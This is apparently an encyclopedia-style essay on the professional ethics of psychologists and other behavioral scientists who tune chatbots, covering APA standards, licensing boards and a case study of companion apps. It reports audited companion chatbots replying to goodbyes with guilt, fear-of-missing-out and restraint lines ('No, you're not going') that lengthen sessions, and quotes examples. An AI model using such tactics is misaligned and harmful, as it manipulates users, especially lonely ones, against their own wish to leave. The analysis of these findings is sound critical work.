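# Professional ethics for behavioral scientists who tune AI products' influence on users

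## Behavioral scientists in AI companies and the rules that bind them

Professional ethics covers the duties people take on when they enter an occupation such as medicine, law or psychology, beyond what the law requires of everyone. Behavioral scientists apply their training in human behavior. Some, such as clinical psychologists and psychiatrists, are licensed to treat patients, while others, such as user researchers and behavioral designers, need no licence. Companies that build chatbots hire both, and these scientists' work affects how a chatbot talks to its users, what it remembers about them and how often they come back.

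The professions wrote most of their rules for work other than tuning AI products. The American Psychological Association (APA), the main professional body for psychologists in the United States, had no ethics code for its first fifty years, as Lowman and Cooper (2018) recount in *Toward More Complex Ethical Models*. The code it adopted in 1953 was 170 pages long and full of case material from members. Lowman and Cooper, who have both served in the APA's governance, argue that even the later versions suit a psychologist with one client better than one who works for an organization. Tuning a chatbot is even less like working with one client, because the person doing it works for an organization and affects millions of people she will never meet.

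### What the work consists of

Much of the work is writing. A behavioral scientist may draft the guideline that sets a chatbot's tone and personality, including how warm it should be, how readily it should disagree, and what it should do when a user is angry. She may write example replies, such as a good answer to someone who has just lost a job. She may also grade the model's outputs by marking the better of two replies to the same message. Other tasks are more like product management, such as deciding what the app stores about a user and when it brings that up again, when it sends notifications, and which numbers count as success. Those numbers often measure engagement, meaning use of the product, through return visits, session length, and messages sent. Engagement tuning means changing a product's design, or a model's training or instructions, to raise those numbers.

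Suppose a psychologist adds a sentence to the tone guideline saying that when a user describes something painful, the response should name the feeling before offering advice. This addition typically reaches users as follows.

1. The psychologist writes the sentence and a few sample replies that follow it.
2. Engineers train the model on those samples and on many more like them, so that it comes to produce replies of that kind.
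3. Graders compare pairs of the model's replies and pick the one that fits the guideline better. Engineers fit a second model, called a reward model, to the graders' choices, and then train the chatbot to produce replies that the reward model scores highly.
4. The company runs an A/B test, an experiment that shows different versions of a product to randomly chosen users. One percent of users might get the new version, and analysts compare their ratings and return visits with everyone else's.
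5. If the numbers look good, the company releases the new version to all its users.

The psychologist loses control early in this sequence. Graders may come to prefer replies that dwell on the feeling and never reach the advice. The A/B test may favor a version that keeps people talking about their pain, because they then send more messages. A company in a hurry can also change millions of conversations in an afternoon by skipping the training and putting the sentence in the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation.

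A change to a widely used product can also affect many people and still be hard to notice. If a product has 100 million users, a change that alters the behavior of one in a thousand affects 100,000 people, more than any clinician's caseload. Individual users are unlikely to notice, and the psychologist could interview users for a month without meeting anyone the change had affected.

### Four kinds of influence

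Influence is part of all this work, as it is of writing road signs, so the ethical disagreements are mostly about the kind of influence. One hypothetical case can illustrate the four kinds that matter. An app has an optional memory feature that stores what users disclose for use in later conversations, and the company wants more people to switch it on.

Informing means giving someone true and relevant facts and leaving the choice to them. For example, a chatbot could tell a user what its memory feature would store, for how long, and how to delete it. Persuading means arguing for one choice with reasons that the person can examine and reject. The chatbot could recommend the feature by pointing out that the user has had to describe her migraines again in each of her last five conversations.

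Manipulation means influencing someone by bypassing their judgment or exploiting weaknesses in it. Suppose an AI app asks a user for permission to store information about her. She has been writing about her mother, who died in the spring, and the reply ends, "I'd hate to forget her." That line gives her no reason to agree and works because she is grieving. Coercion means attaching a penalty to refusal so that the person has no acceptable alternative, as when the app locks her out of two years of past conversations until she agrees.

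Persuasion can be hard to distinguish from manipulation. One rough test is whether the influence would still work if someone explained it to the user. If a designer told a user that the reply mentioned migraines because the feature would save her time, the reason would still hold. If the designer told her that the app had delayed its request until she mentioned her mother, she would probably be angry and no longer persuaded. The test misses some cases. Users may be happy to learn that a company chose a warm tone on purpose, but the tone may still lead them to trust an answer more than its accuracy warrants.

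Manipulation in this sense can also happen without anyone intending it. If a team tests twenty wordings and keeps whichever one brings the most sign-ups, it may well end up with the line about the mother, though nobody set out to exploit grief. A psychologist who approved the test and its measure of success would have chosen neither the words nor the moment. Whether she still did something wrong depends on what duties she had.

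### A job, a profession and the law

Employees owe contractual duties to their company, which can waive them, and most of these duties end with the job. The law binds everyone it covers, and courts and regulators enforce it. Professional duties come with a licence or membership, and professionals owe them partly to people who don't pay them. These duties still apply when a professional changes employers, and no employer can waive them. If a company orders its psychologist to hide a study's risks from the participants, obeying would break her professional code, but refusing could lose her the job.

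The American Psychological Association (APA) *Ethical Principles of Psychologists and Code of Conduct* (2010) requires psychologists to meet its standard wherever it is higher than the law's. When an employer's demands conflict with the code, psychologists must make their commitment to it known and try to resolve the conflict. An amendment that took effect in 2017 left these requirements unchanged. The APA wrote that it did not intend the code as a basis for civil liability, so a user who sues a chatbot company cannot win merely by showing that the company's psychologist broke it.

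The American Psychological Association's ethics code contains both ideals and rules. The ideals are five General Principles: beneficence and nonmaleficence (doing good and avoiding harm), fidelity and responsibility, integrity, justice, and respect for people's rights and dignity. The rules are called standards, and there are 89 of them in ten areas, according to SIOP's *Excerpts from American Psychological Association Ethical Principles of Psychologists*, a selection that the Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology made for psychologists who work with organizations. SIOP considers most of the standards relevant to its members, apart from those on therapy, so a psychologist in a company cannot dismiss the code as meant only for therapists.

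The APA can penalize psychologists only for breaching a standard. It says that using its principles to justify punishment "distorts both their meaning and purpose." This matters for engagement tuning because Principle A, which the APA cannot enforce, closely fits the position of a psychologist at a chatbot company. It asks psychologists to safeguard the welfare of the people they deal with professionally "and other affected persons," and to guard against financial and organizational pressures that might lead them to misuse their influence. Knapp et al. (2026), in *The relationship of foundational ethical principles to enforceable standards*, argue that the APA should derive its standards from its principles. If it did so strictly, the concern for other affected persons would need its own standard.

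The standards also have a weakness, because many of them require only "reasonable" steps. The APA defines reasonable as the prevailing professional judgment of psychologists doing similar work in similar circumstances. Hospital psychologists have thousands of peers to supply that judgment, but few psychologists tune chatbots, and they work for a handful of firms that keep most of the work confidential. The firms' existing practices could therefore end up defining what is reasonable.

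### Who can punish a breach

Licensing boards and professional associations enforce these rules. A licensing board is the state body that grants a professional licence and can restrict or remove it. A professional association is a voluntary organization with power only over its own members. The Canadian Psychological Association, for example, states in *Complaints (Ethics)* that it has no authority to investigate its practitioner members and decides only whether they remain members.

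The APA has moved partly in the same direction. In 2018 it announced that it would accept a complaint against a member only if no other forum could hear it. The psychologist Kenneth Pope objected in *The American Psychological Association Outsources Adjudication of Ethics Complaints* (2018) that a complaint about a psychologist on a company's payroll could now end up with the company's own human resources department. If that happened at an AI company, the firm that ordered the tuning would judge the psychologist who did it.

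Pope may be reading too much into the change. The American Psychological Association's *Complaints Regarding APA Members* lists licensing boards, university grievance procedures and the judge in a custody case as alternatives to an APA complaint, but not employers. A chatbot user could hardly file a grievance with a company's human resources department anyway. According to the same page, though, the APA refuses any case over which a state board has jurisdiction, and its heaviest penalty is expulsion. Its Ethics Committee still judges members, and the APA's *EC Call for Nominations 2027-2029* includes one slate of organizational consulting psychologists, who know what corporate work involves.

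The American Psychological Association (APA) also has ties to the industry. OpenAI's *Working with the American Psychological Association on youth mental health and AI* (2026) announces a joint effort to bring psychological science into AI development for young people. On its website, the APA names Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI as founding supporters of its Center for Behavioral Science and AI. These ties are not evidence of bias, but a user with a complaint about a psychologist at one of those four firms would take it to a body that the firm supports.

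Licensing boards can impose stronger penalties. The Association of State and Provincial Psychology Boards (ASPPB, 2026), which tracks discipline by boards in the United States and Canada, counted 158 disciplinary actions against psychologists in 2025, including 12 revocations and 22 suspensions. The most common specific reasons since 1974 come from clinical practice: sexual misconduct, negligence, and improper relationships with patients. Conflict of interest, about the closest reason to corporate work in the yearly lists, made the top ten in 2021 with 12 cases and in 2023 with 7. These figures don't show whether a board would act over a chatbot, since they leave out complaints that boards dismissed, but they suggest that boards have little experience with such cases.

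State boards also apply different rules. A board that has adopted the APA code can discipline a psychologist under it, even if she is not an APA member. Pope points out that many boards have not adopted the current version.

Other professions have the same double structure. State medical boards license psychiatrists as physicians, and those who join the American Psychiatric Association also accept the medical profession's code, with annotations for psychiatry. One of the association's 72 district branches hears each complaint, and the national ethics committee hears appeals. *Study Shows Ethics Complaints in Psychiatry Could Be Declining* (2022) reports that committee members realized at a 2019 meeting that the last count of complaints dated from 2007. Counselors have the American Counseling Association's *ACA Code of Ethics* (2014), which opens with a section on the counseling relationship.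 The association planned to publish a replacement in the fall of 2026.

Behavior analysts specialize in how rewards and other consequences shape what people do. Most work with autistic children, but their expertise is relevant to engagement tuning. The Behavior Analyst Certification Board, a private body, certifies them, and many states also license them.

Abroad, the state has a larger role. The International Association of Applied Psychology's *Global Developments in Ethics Relevant to Psychology* reports that the Psychology Board of Australia has held every psychologist in the country to its own code since 1 December 2025, while the Australian Psychological Society's code governs only the society's members. In the United Kingdom, the Health and Care Professions Council registers practitioner psychologists. Only registrants may call themselves clinical or occupational psychologists, but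 anyone may use the title "psychologist" alone.

| Who | Which rules | Who can punish a breach | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensed psychologist (US) | State law and board rules, which in some states include the APA code | State psychology board | Reprimand, probation, suspension or loss of licence |
| APA member, licensed or not | APA code | APA Ethics Committee, if no other forum can hear the case | At most, expulsion and notice to others |
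| Psychiatrist (US) | State medical law; for association members, the medical code with psychiatric annotations | State medical board; the association's district branch | Restriction or loss of licence; at most, expulsion from the association |
| Counselor (US) | State law and board rules; for association members, the ACA code | State counseling board; American Counseling Association | Restriction or loss of licence; at most, expulsion from the association |
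| Certified behavior analyst | The certification board's ethics code; state law where a licence exists | Behavior Analyst Certification Board; state board | Suspension or loss of certification; restriction or loss of licence |
| UK practitioner psychologist | Health and Care Professions Council standards | The council's tribunal | Caution, conditions on practice, suspension or removal from the register |
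| Australian psychologist | Psychology Board code | Psychology Board; a state or territory tribunal | Caution, conditions on practice, suspension or loss of registration |
| Researcher with no licence, certificate or membership | No professional code; company policy and general law | The employer; courts and regulators | Dismissal; whatever the law provides |

### Same task, different rules

The last row of the table probably describes many of the people who do this work. Consider a team of four who grade chatbot replies against one rubric, which gives extra credit for ending with a question because that lengthens sessions. One is a licensed clinical psychologist, another is a certified behavior analyst, the third has a doctorate in social psychology and an APA membership but no licence, and the fourth studied design. If the rubric turned out to exploit lonely users, the clinician might have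 to answer to a state board and the behavior analyst to the certification board. The APA might agree to hear a complaint about the social psychologist, since no licensing board could, while the designer would answer to the employer that wrote the rubric.

An employer can exploit this difference without meaning to. If the clinician refuses to use the rubric, her manager can give her share of the grading to the designer, and users get the same chatbot, because the code governs her conduct and not the product. Her refusal still has some value, since an objection based on a published code is harder to dismiss than personal distaste.

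Membership in a professional association is voluntary, and an association can no longer discipline a member who resigns, though it may publicize the resignation. The American Psychiatric Association requires a notice in its newspaper when a member resigns during an ethics investigation. One such notice, *Resignation* in Psychiatric News, is two sentences long and gives the member's name and city. The American Psychological Association keeps a list of members who were expelled or who resigned under investigation, but only current members can read it.

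A licence is harder to give up because clinicians need one to see patients, but tuning a chatbot requires none. If a board revokes a psychologist's licence, she must stop treating patients but can keep designing the product that led to the complaint. If she has already left clinical work for good, revocation, the heaviest penalty in the table, takes away a licence she no longer uses.

### Is a product manager still a psychologist?

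Even a licensed APA member can fall outside the code, depending on what she is doing. The code covers only what psychologists do in their "scientific, educational, or professional roles as psychologists." The APA's long list of examples includes organizational consulting, program design and evaluation, and administration. The code excludes purely private conduct. A product launch is not private conduct, but a clinical psychologist employed as a product manager is not necessarily acting as a psychologist when she launches one.

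Lowman and Cooper consider whether the ethics code binds psychologists who have become senior managers in hospitals, universities and corporations. They write that such managers are arguably not working as psychologists, and that the code then does not bind them unless their terms of employment say it does. They see consultants differently, since clients presumably hire a consulting psychologist for her psychological knowledge. They also note that many psychologists in organizations leave "psychologist" off their business cards because it distances them from their colleagues, and that one who calls herself an organization development consultant in effect claims to be doing something other than psychology. Most states have no licensing exemption for corporate settings, so a new job title does not obviously change a psychologist's legal position. But it does make a complaint less likely, since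 few users would think of reporting a product manager to a psychology board.

It helps to ask whether a clinician is acting as a psychologist in each task, rather than in her job as a whole. When she sets a launch date or defends a budget, she is doing what any manager does. When she writes the rubric for replies to users who mention suicide, she is clearly acting as a psychologist, because the company gave her that task on account of her training. The case is harder when she makes seven-day return visits the measure of success for the chatbot's new personality. A colleague with a business degree could have made the same choice, but she has reason to know how loneliness and unpredictable rewards affect people's habits, and he may not.

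That choice shapes the chatbot more than the rubric or the launch date does, but under the present wording it is harder to classify as psychological work than the rubric is. There is a good argument that the code should cover it, because she is applying knowledge of behavior to change behavior, and program design is on the APA's own list. But if somebody complained, she would have a respectable defense, and Lowman and Cooper observe that licensing boards understandably do not want to judge psychologists who have become administrators.

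The Canadian Psychological Association's code, which Lowman and Cooper quote, also covers only what psychologists do as psychologists, but it makes an exception for personal behavior that undermines public trust in the discipline. A Canadian regulator might use that exception to act over a notorious chatbot without first deciding whether its product manager had been working as a psychologist. Lowman and Cooper doubt that such a brief clause would survive a legal challenge in a marginal case. The APA may end up closer to the Canadian position by another route. Its draft replacement code, *Ethical Principles of Psychologists and Code of Conduct* (2024), drops the words "as psychologists" from this passage and refers to "other professional roles," which would include product management.

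## Companion chatbots that resist goodbyes: the duties applied to one assignment

Companion chatbots, such as Replika and Character.AI, are AI products designed to act as a friend, partner or confidant. Their makers earn money mostly from subscriptions, in-app purchases and advertising, so they have a reason to keep people talking. Many people use general assistants in a similar way. The Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026) at Elon University found that 27 percent of American adults who use the internet have social interactions with systems such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude.

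A companion-app company could ask a psychologist to write its chatbot's replies to users who are about to leave. This assignment is a good test of the APA code because researchers have measured how such replies affect people.

### What the apps did when users said goodbye

*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) begins by counting how often people say goodbye to a chatbot instead of just closing it. The share of conversations with a goodbye ranged from 11.5 to 23.2 percent across three collections, and rose with conversation length. A goodbye is useful to a company because it shows that the user is about to leave while she can still read one more reply.

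The researchers then audited six popular companion apps. OpenAI's GPT-4o simulated a user who exchanged four messages with the companion and then signed off with a line such as "I think I'll log off now." They ran 200 of these conversations per app, and two of the researchers sorted the 1,200 replies by hand. They counted a reply as manipulative if it used at least one of six tactics, which ranged from complaining that the user was leaving too soon to pretending to hold the user back.

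By that count, 59 percent of PolyBuzz's replies were manipulative, as were 57 percent of Talkie's, 31 percent of Replika's, 26.5 percent of Character.AI's and 13.5 percent of Chai's. Flourish, a wellness app that operates as a public benefit corporation, produced none. The paper's headline figure of 37.4 percent is the average for the other five apps, and including Flourish would lower it to 31 percent.

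These replies came after only four exchanges, so users did not have to be devoted to an app to receive them. De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether anyone intended the replies. A developer may have put them in the chatbot's instructions, or they may have emerged from training that rewarded long conversations. A psychologist who joined one of these companies might therefore find that its chatbot already resisted goodbyes before she had written anything for it.

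### What the replies did to people

To test whether the tactics work, the researchers had 1,161 adults chat for fifteen minutes with a GPT-4 companion called Jessie. Each participant then sent a goodbye and received either a kind farewell or one of five manipulative replies adapted from the audit. Participants could then click an "End Conversation" button that appeared or keep chatting for up to ten more minutes.

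In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange on a fictional companion app that included either a neutral farewell or one of the same five replies, then rated how likely they were to stop using the app. The table shows these results with those of the audit. The audit shares add up to more than 100 percent because a reply could use more than one tactic.

| Tactic | Example | Share of manipulative replies in the audit | Average seconds in the chat after the goodbye | Intention to quit the app (0 to 100) |
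|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (comparison) | A kind or neutral farewell | | 16 | 46 |
| Leaving too soon | "You're leaving already?" | 34% | 43 | 48 |
| Fear of missing out | "I want to say one more thing" | 16% | 98 | 43 |
| Emotional neglect | "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 21% | 42 | 70 |
| Pressure to respond | "You're just going to leave?" | 20% | 55 | 60 |
| Restraint | "No, you're not going." | 13% | 63 | 74 |
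| Ignoring the goodbye | The chatbot carries on as before | 3% | Not tested | Not tested |

All five replies kept people in the chat longer than the kind farewell did. The promise of "one more thing" worked best, drawing an average of 3.6 more messages, against 0.23 after the kind farewell. The paper's claim of a fourteenfold increase comes from this comparison and sounds larger than it is because the starting figure was close to zero. The gain per person was a little over three messages and about 82 seconds. That is a small burden on one user, but it would matter to a company whose users say goodbye millions of times a day.

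Participants' questionnaire answers suggested that curiosity kept them chatting after the "one more thing" reply and that all five replies made them angry. The anger led them to write more, as if they were answering back, but not to stay longer. Enjoyment did not explain why they stayed. Guilt did not explain their behavior either, though the researchers had expected little guilt after a single short chat.

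They also read 250 of the conversations that had continued. In about three quarters, the person repeated that she wanted to go, and in 43 percent she was polite about it. When a companion said it feared being left alone, one participant assured it, "You have been more than enough."

Another experiment, with 1,160 people, compared five-minute and fifteen-minute chats. The "one more thing" reply worked equally well after both, so the tactic does not need an established bond. People who saw the reply expected no more enjoyment from continuing than people who saw a plain farewell.

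Cruder tactics provoked more backlash against the company. Restraint and emotional neglect made people much more likely to say that they would quit the app, that they would warn others about it, and that the company deserved a lawsuit. The "one more thing" reply had no measurable effect on any of these, even though people rated it as more manipulative than the neutral farewell. These were reactions to an imagined app, and people who have talked to the same companion for a year may react differently. If the pattern holds, though, a company that tracks its cancellations will drop restraint and emotional neglect but keep the "one more thing" reply, which holds users longest. The company's self-interest would not protect users from that reply, so a professional duty would matter most there.

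It also fits the definition of manipulation well. If users were told that the chatbot had nothing in particular to add and that the line was meant to lengthen the session, their curiosity would disappear.

### The assignment under the current code

Suppose a companion-app company employs a licensed clinical psychologist who belongs to the APA. Her manager asks her to write fifty sample replies to goodbyes, which engineers will use to train the chatbot. The only measure of success is how long users' sessions last. The company chose her because she has spent years treating lonely and bereaved people. The task draws on that training, so she does it as a psychologist and the APA's ethics code applies.

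SIOP's excerpts contain all but two of the standards she would need to check. Those two, on the basis for professional judgments and on informed consent, are in the American Psychological Association's *2002 Ethics Code* (2002), and later amendments did not change them.

Standard 2.01, which keeps psychologists within the "boundaries of their competence," clearly applies. Her clinical work has taught her what a clinging farewell can do to a lonely person, but probably not how a language model generalizes from fifty examples. Writing for companion chatbots is an emerging area with no recognized training, so part (e) of the standard still requires her to take reasonable steps to make her work competent and to protect clients, research participants "and others from harm."

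Standard 2.04, which requires psychologists to base their work on "established scientific and professional knowledge," clearly applies too. Her choice of technique could meet it uncomfortably easily, since De Freitas and colleagues have shown which replies lengthen a session. The standard places more of a limit on what she tells her manager. If she says that longer sessions are good for users, she needs evidence, and there is much less evidence for that.

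Standard 1.01 requires psychologists to take reasonable steps when they "learn of misuse or misrepresentation of their work." A company that uses the replies as commissioned is not misusing them, but the standard arguably applies later if the psychologist writes gentle farewells and training and A/B tests turn them into pleas not to leave. Once she learns of this, she has to try to correct it, for example by asking the engineers to remove her samples or retrain the model. The standard does not require her to look for misuse, so a psychologist who never opens the dashboard may never have to act.

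Standard 1.03, which the APA strengthened after the dispute over military interrogations, covers employers' demands that conflict with the code. She could follow it by writing to the product lead, citing the standard at stake and proposing farewells that let the user leave. If he refuses, the code does not require her to resign or warn users, but she still may not do what it forbids. Standard 1.03 applies only if another standard forbids the replies, so her dislike of the work would not be enough to invoke it.

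Standard 3.06, on conflicts of interest, requires psychologists to refuse a role when financial or other interests "could reasonably be expected to" impair their objectivity. Whether it applies here depends on how the company pays her. An ordinary salary cannot be enough to create a conflict, or no psychologist could work for a company. A bonus tied to session length would be different, because she would be judging whether replies harm users while earning more from replies that keep them chatting.

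Standard 3.08 forbids exploitation, but it probably does not cover this case, even though the word fits in its everyday sense. The standard protects only people over whom psychologists have "supervisory, evaluative or other authority," such as patients, students and employees. The psychologist cannot grade, discharge or dismiss a user, and does not know who the user is. The company may have great power over someone who depends on its chatbot, but that power is hard to call the psychologist's authority.

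It is clearer that Standard 3.10 does not require her to get users' consent. The standard requires informed consent when psychologists conduct research or provide assessment, therapy, counseling or consulting services. Her service is to the company, which has agreed to it. If she later helps test the replies on users, that may count as research, which is a separate question.

Standard 3.11, on services delivered "to or through organizations," comes closer. Psychologists must give clients "and when appropriate those directly affected by the services" advance information that includes the service's nature, purpose and likely uses. Users are directly affected by replies written to keep them in a chat, so the standard arguably applies. The company would have to tell them something like "Our chatbot's farewells are written to make you stay longer," which would undo much of the effect. The company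 could argue that no notice is needed because the standard says "when appropriate." If her role prevents her from telling users, she must tell them that at the outset, which is hard to imagine in an app. Still, this is the only standard on the list that could lead to users being told the purpose of the replies.

### Do users count as "others with whom they work"?

Standard 3.04 requires psychologists to take reasonable steps to avoid harm, and it would be the natural basis for a complaint about the farewell replies. It protects patients, students, supervisees, research participants, organizational clients "and others with whom they work." The standard covers the chatbot's users only if that last phrase, which the code does not define, includes millions of people whom the psychologist never meets.

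On the narrow reading, standard 3.04 does not cover the chatbot's users. Everyone else on its list has a direct relationship with the psychologist, and "others with whom they work" would naturally mean people such as colleagues or a client's staff. The drafters used broader terms elsewhere, such as "other affected persons" in Principle A, "those directly affected by the services" in standard 3.11, and "others" in standard 2.01(e), but used none of them in 3.04. Fairness also supports this reading, since a board should not take away someone's licence under a rule she could reasonably have read differently. And if 3.04 covered everyone whom a psychologist's work affects, a psychologist who wrote a self-help book would owe the duty to every reader.

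On the broad reading, the psychologist is working with the chatbot's users, because her replies address each user in the first person and respond to what that user has just said, whereas a book says the same thing to everybody. If a psychologist wrote the lines of an automated therapy program, few people would deny that she was working with its users. The code's introduction extends it to the internet and other electronic communication, so she and the users don't have to be in the same room. The introduction also asks psychologists to consider the General Principles when they decide what to do, and Principle A concerns the people psychologists work with.

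I think the narrow reading would probably win before a licensing board, because the differences in wording are hard to explain away. The companion app is also a weaker case than the therapy program, whose users are seeking the kind of help a psychologist gives. Even under the narrow reading, 3.04 protects any users she interviews and anyone in a pilot group for the replies, because they are research participants or people with whom she works. It also protects the company, her organizational client.

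On the narrow reading, the psychologist should advise against replies that pretend to restrain users, for the company's sake, because the farewell study suggests they may drive users away and expose the company to lawsuits. Awkwardly, the same duty gives her no reason to object to the "one more thing" reply, which doesn't harm the company.

Standard 2.01(e) applies because the field is new, and it covers protecting "others from harm" whether or not the psychologist works with them. A complaint about the farewell replies would therefore be stronger under this standard than under 3.04. She could answer that the standard is about incompetence, and that her replies did exactly what a competent writer would make them do. That defense is reasonable, but the standard requires protection from harm as well as competent work, so competence alone should not satisfy it. Even so, it requires only "reasonable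 steps."

A more general objection is that none of this is surprising, because the code was not made for such work. Lowman and Cooper point out that references to organizational and group clients, along with standard 3.11, first appeared in the 2002 revision. A company might conclude from this that clinical duties do not belong in consumer products, where users are customers and consumer law already protects them, while a critic might conclude that the code lets psychologists do things to customers that they could never do to patients.

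The standards on consent and exploitation are written for psychologists who work directly with a person, so they fail when the psychologist never meets the users. The standards on competence, scientific basis, misuse and organizational pressure still apply well, because they concern the psychologist's own conduct. The code lacks a clear duty to people who are affected by the work but are not clients. The American Psychological Association's draft replacement mentions artificial intelligence in its scope, and its drafters could add such a duty.

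### Whether comfort could justify longer sessions

The psychologist might defend the assignment by arguing that lonely people benefit from company and that longer sessions give them more of it. This has some merit. De Freitas, who led the farewell study, has found in other work that AI companions can reduce loneliness, largely because users feel heard. Dolan (2026), in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI chatbots*, mentions a survey of students who used Replika, in which 90 percent reported loneliness and 90 percent felt moderate to high social support from the chatbot.

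Some users object to being treated as victims. In Axios' *AI companions are filling the human connection gaps* (2026), Kay, who calls her AI companion her husband, says that people who choose such companions are "lonely, not stupid" and that most of them know what they are doing.

The defense can also draw on a review that Dolan reports, by the psychologists Onour Impram and Attila Szabo and their colleagues. They examined 12 studies of robots and chatbots from 2010 to 2025 and asked what each had measured. In psychology, attachment means wanting to stay close to someone, turning to them in distress, drawing enough security from them to explore the world, and suffering when separated. Addiction requires a loss of control, use that crowds out the rest of life, or use that continues despite harm. Impram and Szabo concluded that the studies fell short of showing either attachment or addiction.

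Other researchers disagree. According to Harvard's D3 research institute, De Freitas argues that companion users show all four signs of attachment, based partly on a study of 14 Replika users. A study that small can show that such feelings occur, but it is weak evidence of how common they are. Treuer and Incze (2026) propose treating intensive chatbot use within a framework of behavioral addiction, but their paper, *Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk*, is a viewpoint article based on emerging clinical observations.

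There is stronger evidence that users are distressed than that they have any diagnosable condition. When Replika removed its erotic role play, users reacted with grief and anger. *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots* compares this reaction to withdrawal but notes that it may not be clinically diagnosable. Boles (2026), in *Chatbot attachment issues*, reports a newer study in which some users grieved after a companion's personality update. The review *Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief* includes interviews with 25 people in Norway, in which users described mourning a bond they felt they had lost after updates and technical faults.

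For a psychologist, then, the Impram and Szabo review is a reason to avoid the word "addiction" in a meeting, but it does not show that longer sessions are harmless. Their set of studies was small and, by their own account, incomplete. They had also lost the records of their original search and had to recheck the sources. Harm in the APA code does not have to amount to a disorder, so someone who loses an hour of sleep every night because a chatbot keeps prolonging the conversation is harmed whether or not a clinician would diagnose one.

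To rely on the defense, the psychologist would need to know several things that current evidence does not establish, most importantly whether the extra minutes are what comfort people. A user who feels better after talking to a companion for half an hour has usually benefited before saying goodbye. In the farewell experiments, people who stayed were curious or annoyed, and most repeated that they wanted to leave. Evidence that companionship helps therefore does not show that resisting a goodbye helps. The appeal to users' choices has the same problem, because if Kay knows what she is doing, she also knows when she wants to stop.

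She would also need to know which users stay longest. According to *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots*, one study of Replika users found that problematic use was associated with loneliness, trust in the chatbot and a tendency to see it as a person. So the people with the most to gain from company may also find it hardest to leave. Even if the chatbot benefits users on average, it could leave these users worse off.

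Longer sessions may also replace time with other people. *Study finds AI companions boost mental health while damaging offline connections* (Petrova, 2026) reports both a benefit and a harm, and a company that measured only mood would miss the harm. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* describes a survey of 404 people in which problematic use helped to explain the link between longer sessions and loneliness. But a survey at one point in time cannot show whether long sessions make people lonely or lonely people have longer sessions. The same paper describes a 28-day trial with 981 ChatGPT users, in which heavier use was also associated with more loneliness and dependence. Participants chose how much to use the chatbot, so the direction of cause is uncertain there too.

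Session length cannot settle any of this because, as *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* points out, the same amount of use can mean casual enjoyment, some extra reassurance, or a central role in managing distress. The company hired the psychologist partly because she can tell these apart in a patient, but it has given her a measure that does not distinguish them.

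She could ask the company for better evidence, such as next-day follow-ups asking users whether they had wanted to keep talking, how they slept, and whether they had seen anyone. If people who got the hook were glad of it, the defense would be much stronger. Without such data, under standard 2.04, she should not present comfort as the reason for the replies.

### A break reminder and a therapist on the payroll

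The standards apply differently when the assignment changes. The table compares the farewell replies with two other cases. In one, the same psychologist writes a reminder to take a break after an hour of chatting, of the kind some companion-chatbot laws require. In the other, the company offers its users sessions with a therapist who works for it.

| Standard | Farewell replies | Break reminder | Therapist employed by the app |
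|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 Misuse of work | Arguably, if the company distorts them | Arguably, if the company weakens or oversells it | Arguably, if the company uses the therapy to advertise the app |
| 1.03 Organizational demands | Only if another standard forbids them | Only if the company asks for a sham | Clearly, if the company limits what the therapist may advise |
| 2.01 and 2.04 Competence and scientific basis | Clearly | Clearly | Clearly |
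| 3.04 Avoiding harm | Clearly for the company, arguably for users | The same | Clearly for each client |
| 3.06 Conflict of interest | Arguably, depending on pay | Hardly | Clearly |
| 3.08 Exploitation | Probably not | Probably not | Clearly |
| 3.10 Informed consent | No, unless she tests them on users | No, unless she tests it on users | Clearly |
| 3.11 Services through organizations | Arguably, and disclosure defeats the purpose | Arguably, and easy to satisfy | Clearly |

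The break reminder is an easier case mainly because the company can tell users that it wants them to rest without making the message less effective. The psychologist still needs some reason to believe that reminders help, and needs to take care over when they appear. A user who has just written that she cannot face the night alone should not get a reminder to take a break.

The company can also ruin a good reminder through testing. Suppose it tries ten wordings and keeps the one that brings users back soonest. That wording may be one that hardly anyone obeys, or one that ends with "I'll have something to tell you when you're back." The psychologist then has grounds to object under standard 1.01. If the company advertises the reminder as proof that psychologists designed the app for users' well-being, she cannot endorse that claim, because standard 5.01 forbids knowingly false or deceptive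 public statements about one's own work or one's organization's.

The therapist's job is based on a real advertisement, which Chatbots Behaving Badly, a commentary site, described in August 2026. EVA AI, a company that sells romantic AI characters, was seeking a licensed therapist or counselor for what it called the first "AI Companionship Therapist," a remote job at $200 a session. Applicants needed no experience with AI, since the company would teach them. EVA AI had not announced an appointment, but users could join a waitlist for sessions on the same page as the advertisement.

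People with AI partners may need specialized therapists. TechRadar's *When AI dating goes wrong* (2026) reports that EVA AI surveyed 1,000 adults with AI partners. Of these, 72 percent wished that some therapists specialized in such relationships, and 68 percent said an argument with their AI affected the rest of their day. As Chatbots Behaving Badly points out, no public report explains how the company chose the respondents, and a company recruiting such a therapist has an interest in the result.

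The conflict of interest comes from what the company sells. EVA AI promises in its Apple app store description that users will get closer to their character over time, and states that the app gives no psychological advice. Users pay for some romantic messages with an in-app currency called neurons. A therapist may sometimes have to advise a client to use the app less, or to delete it, while working for the company that loses the revenue. This is about as clear a conflict under standard 3.06 as corporate work offers. A psychologist who took the job would also need to inform every client of who was paying for the therapy, what the company could learn from the sessions, and whether she was free to recommend leaving the app. The advertisement did not specify who would pay, how the company would handle clinical records, or whether the therapist could refer clients to someone independent.

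A contract could make the job acceptable by guaranteeing that the company sees no records, pays the therapist the same whether or not clients stay on the app, and lets her refer any client elsewhere. It could also let her report recurring problems to the product team without identifying clients. If ten clients tell her that the character begs them not to log off, for example, the designers should know.

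The person who takes the job may not be a psychologist, since the advertisement accepts counselors. Jaime Bronstein, EVA AI's current relationship expert, is a licensed clinical social worker, and the APA code does not bind her. But therapists in any of these professions hold a licence and know who their clients are, and an unhappy client could name the therapist in a complaint to the licensing board. A user kept awake by a chatbot's farewell replies would first have to find out that a psychologist had written them.

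## Psychologists in military interrogation: how a code was changed and enforced

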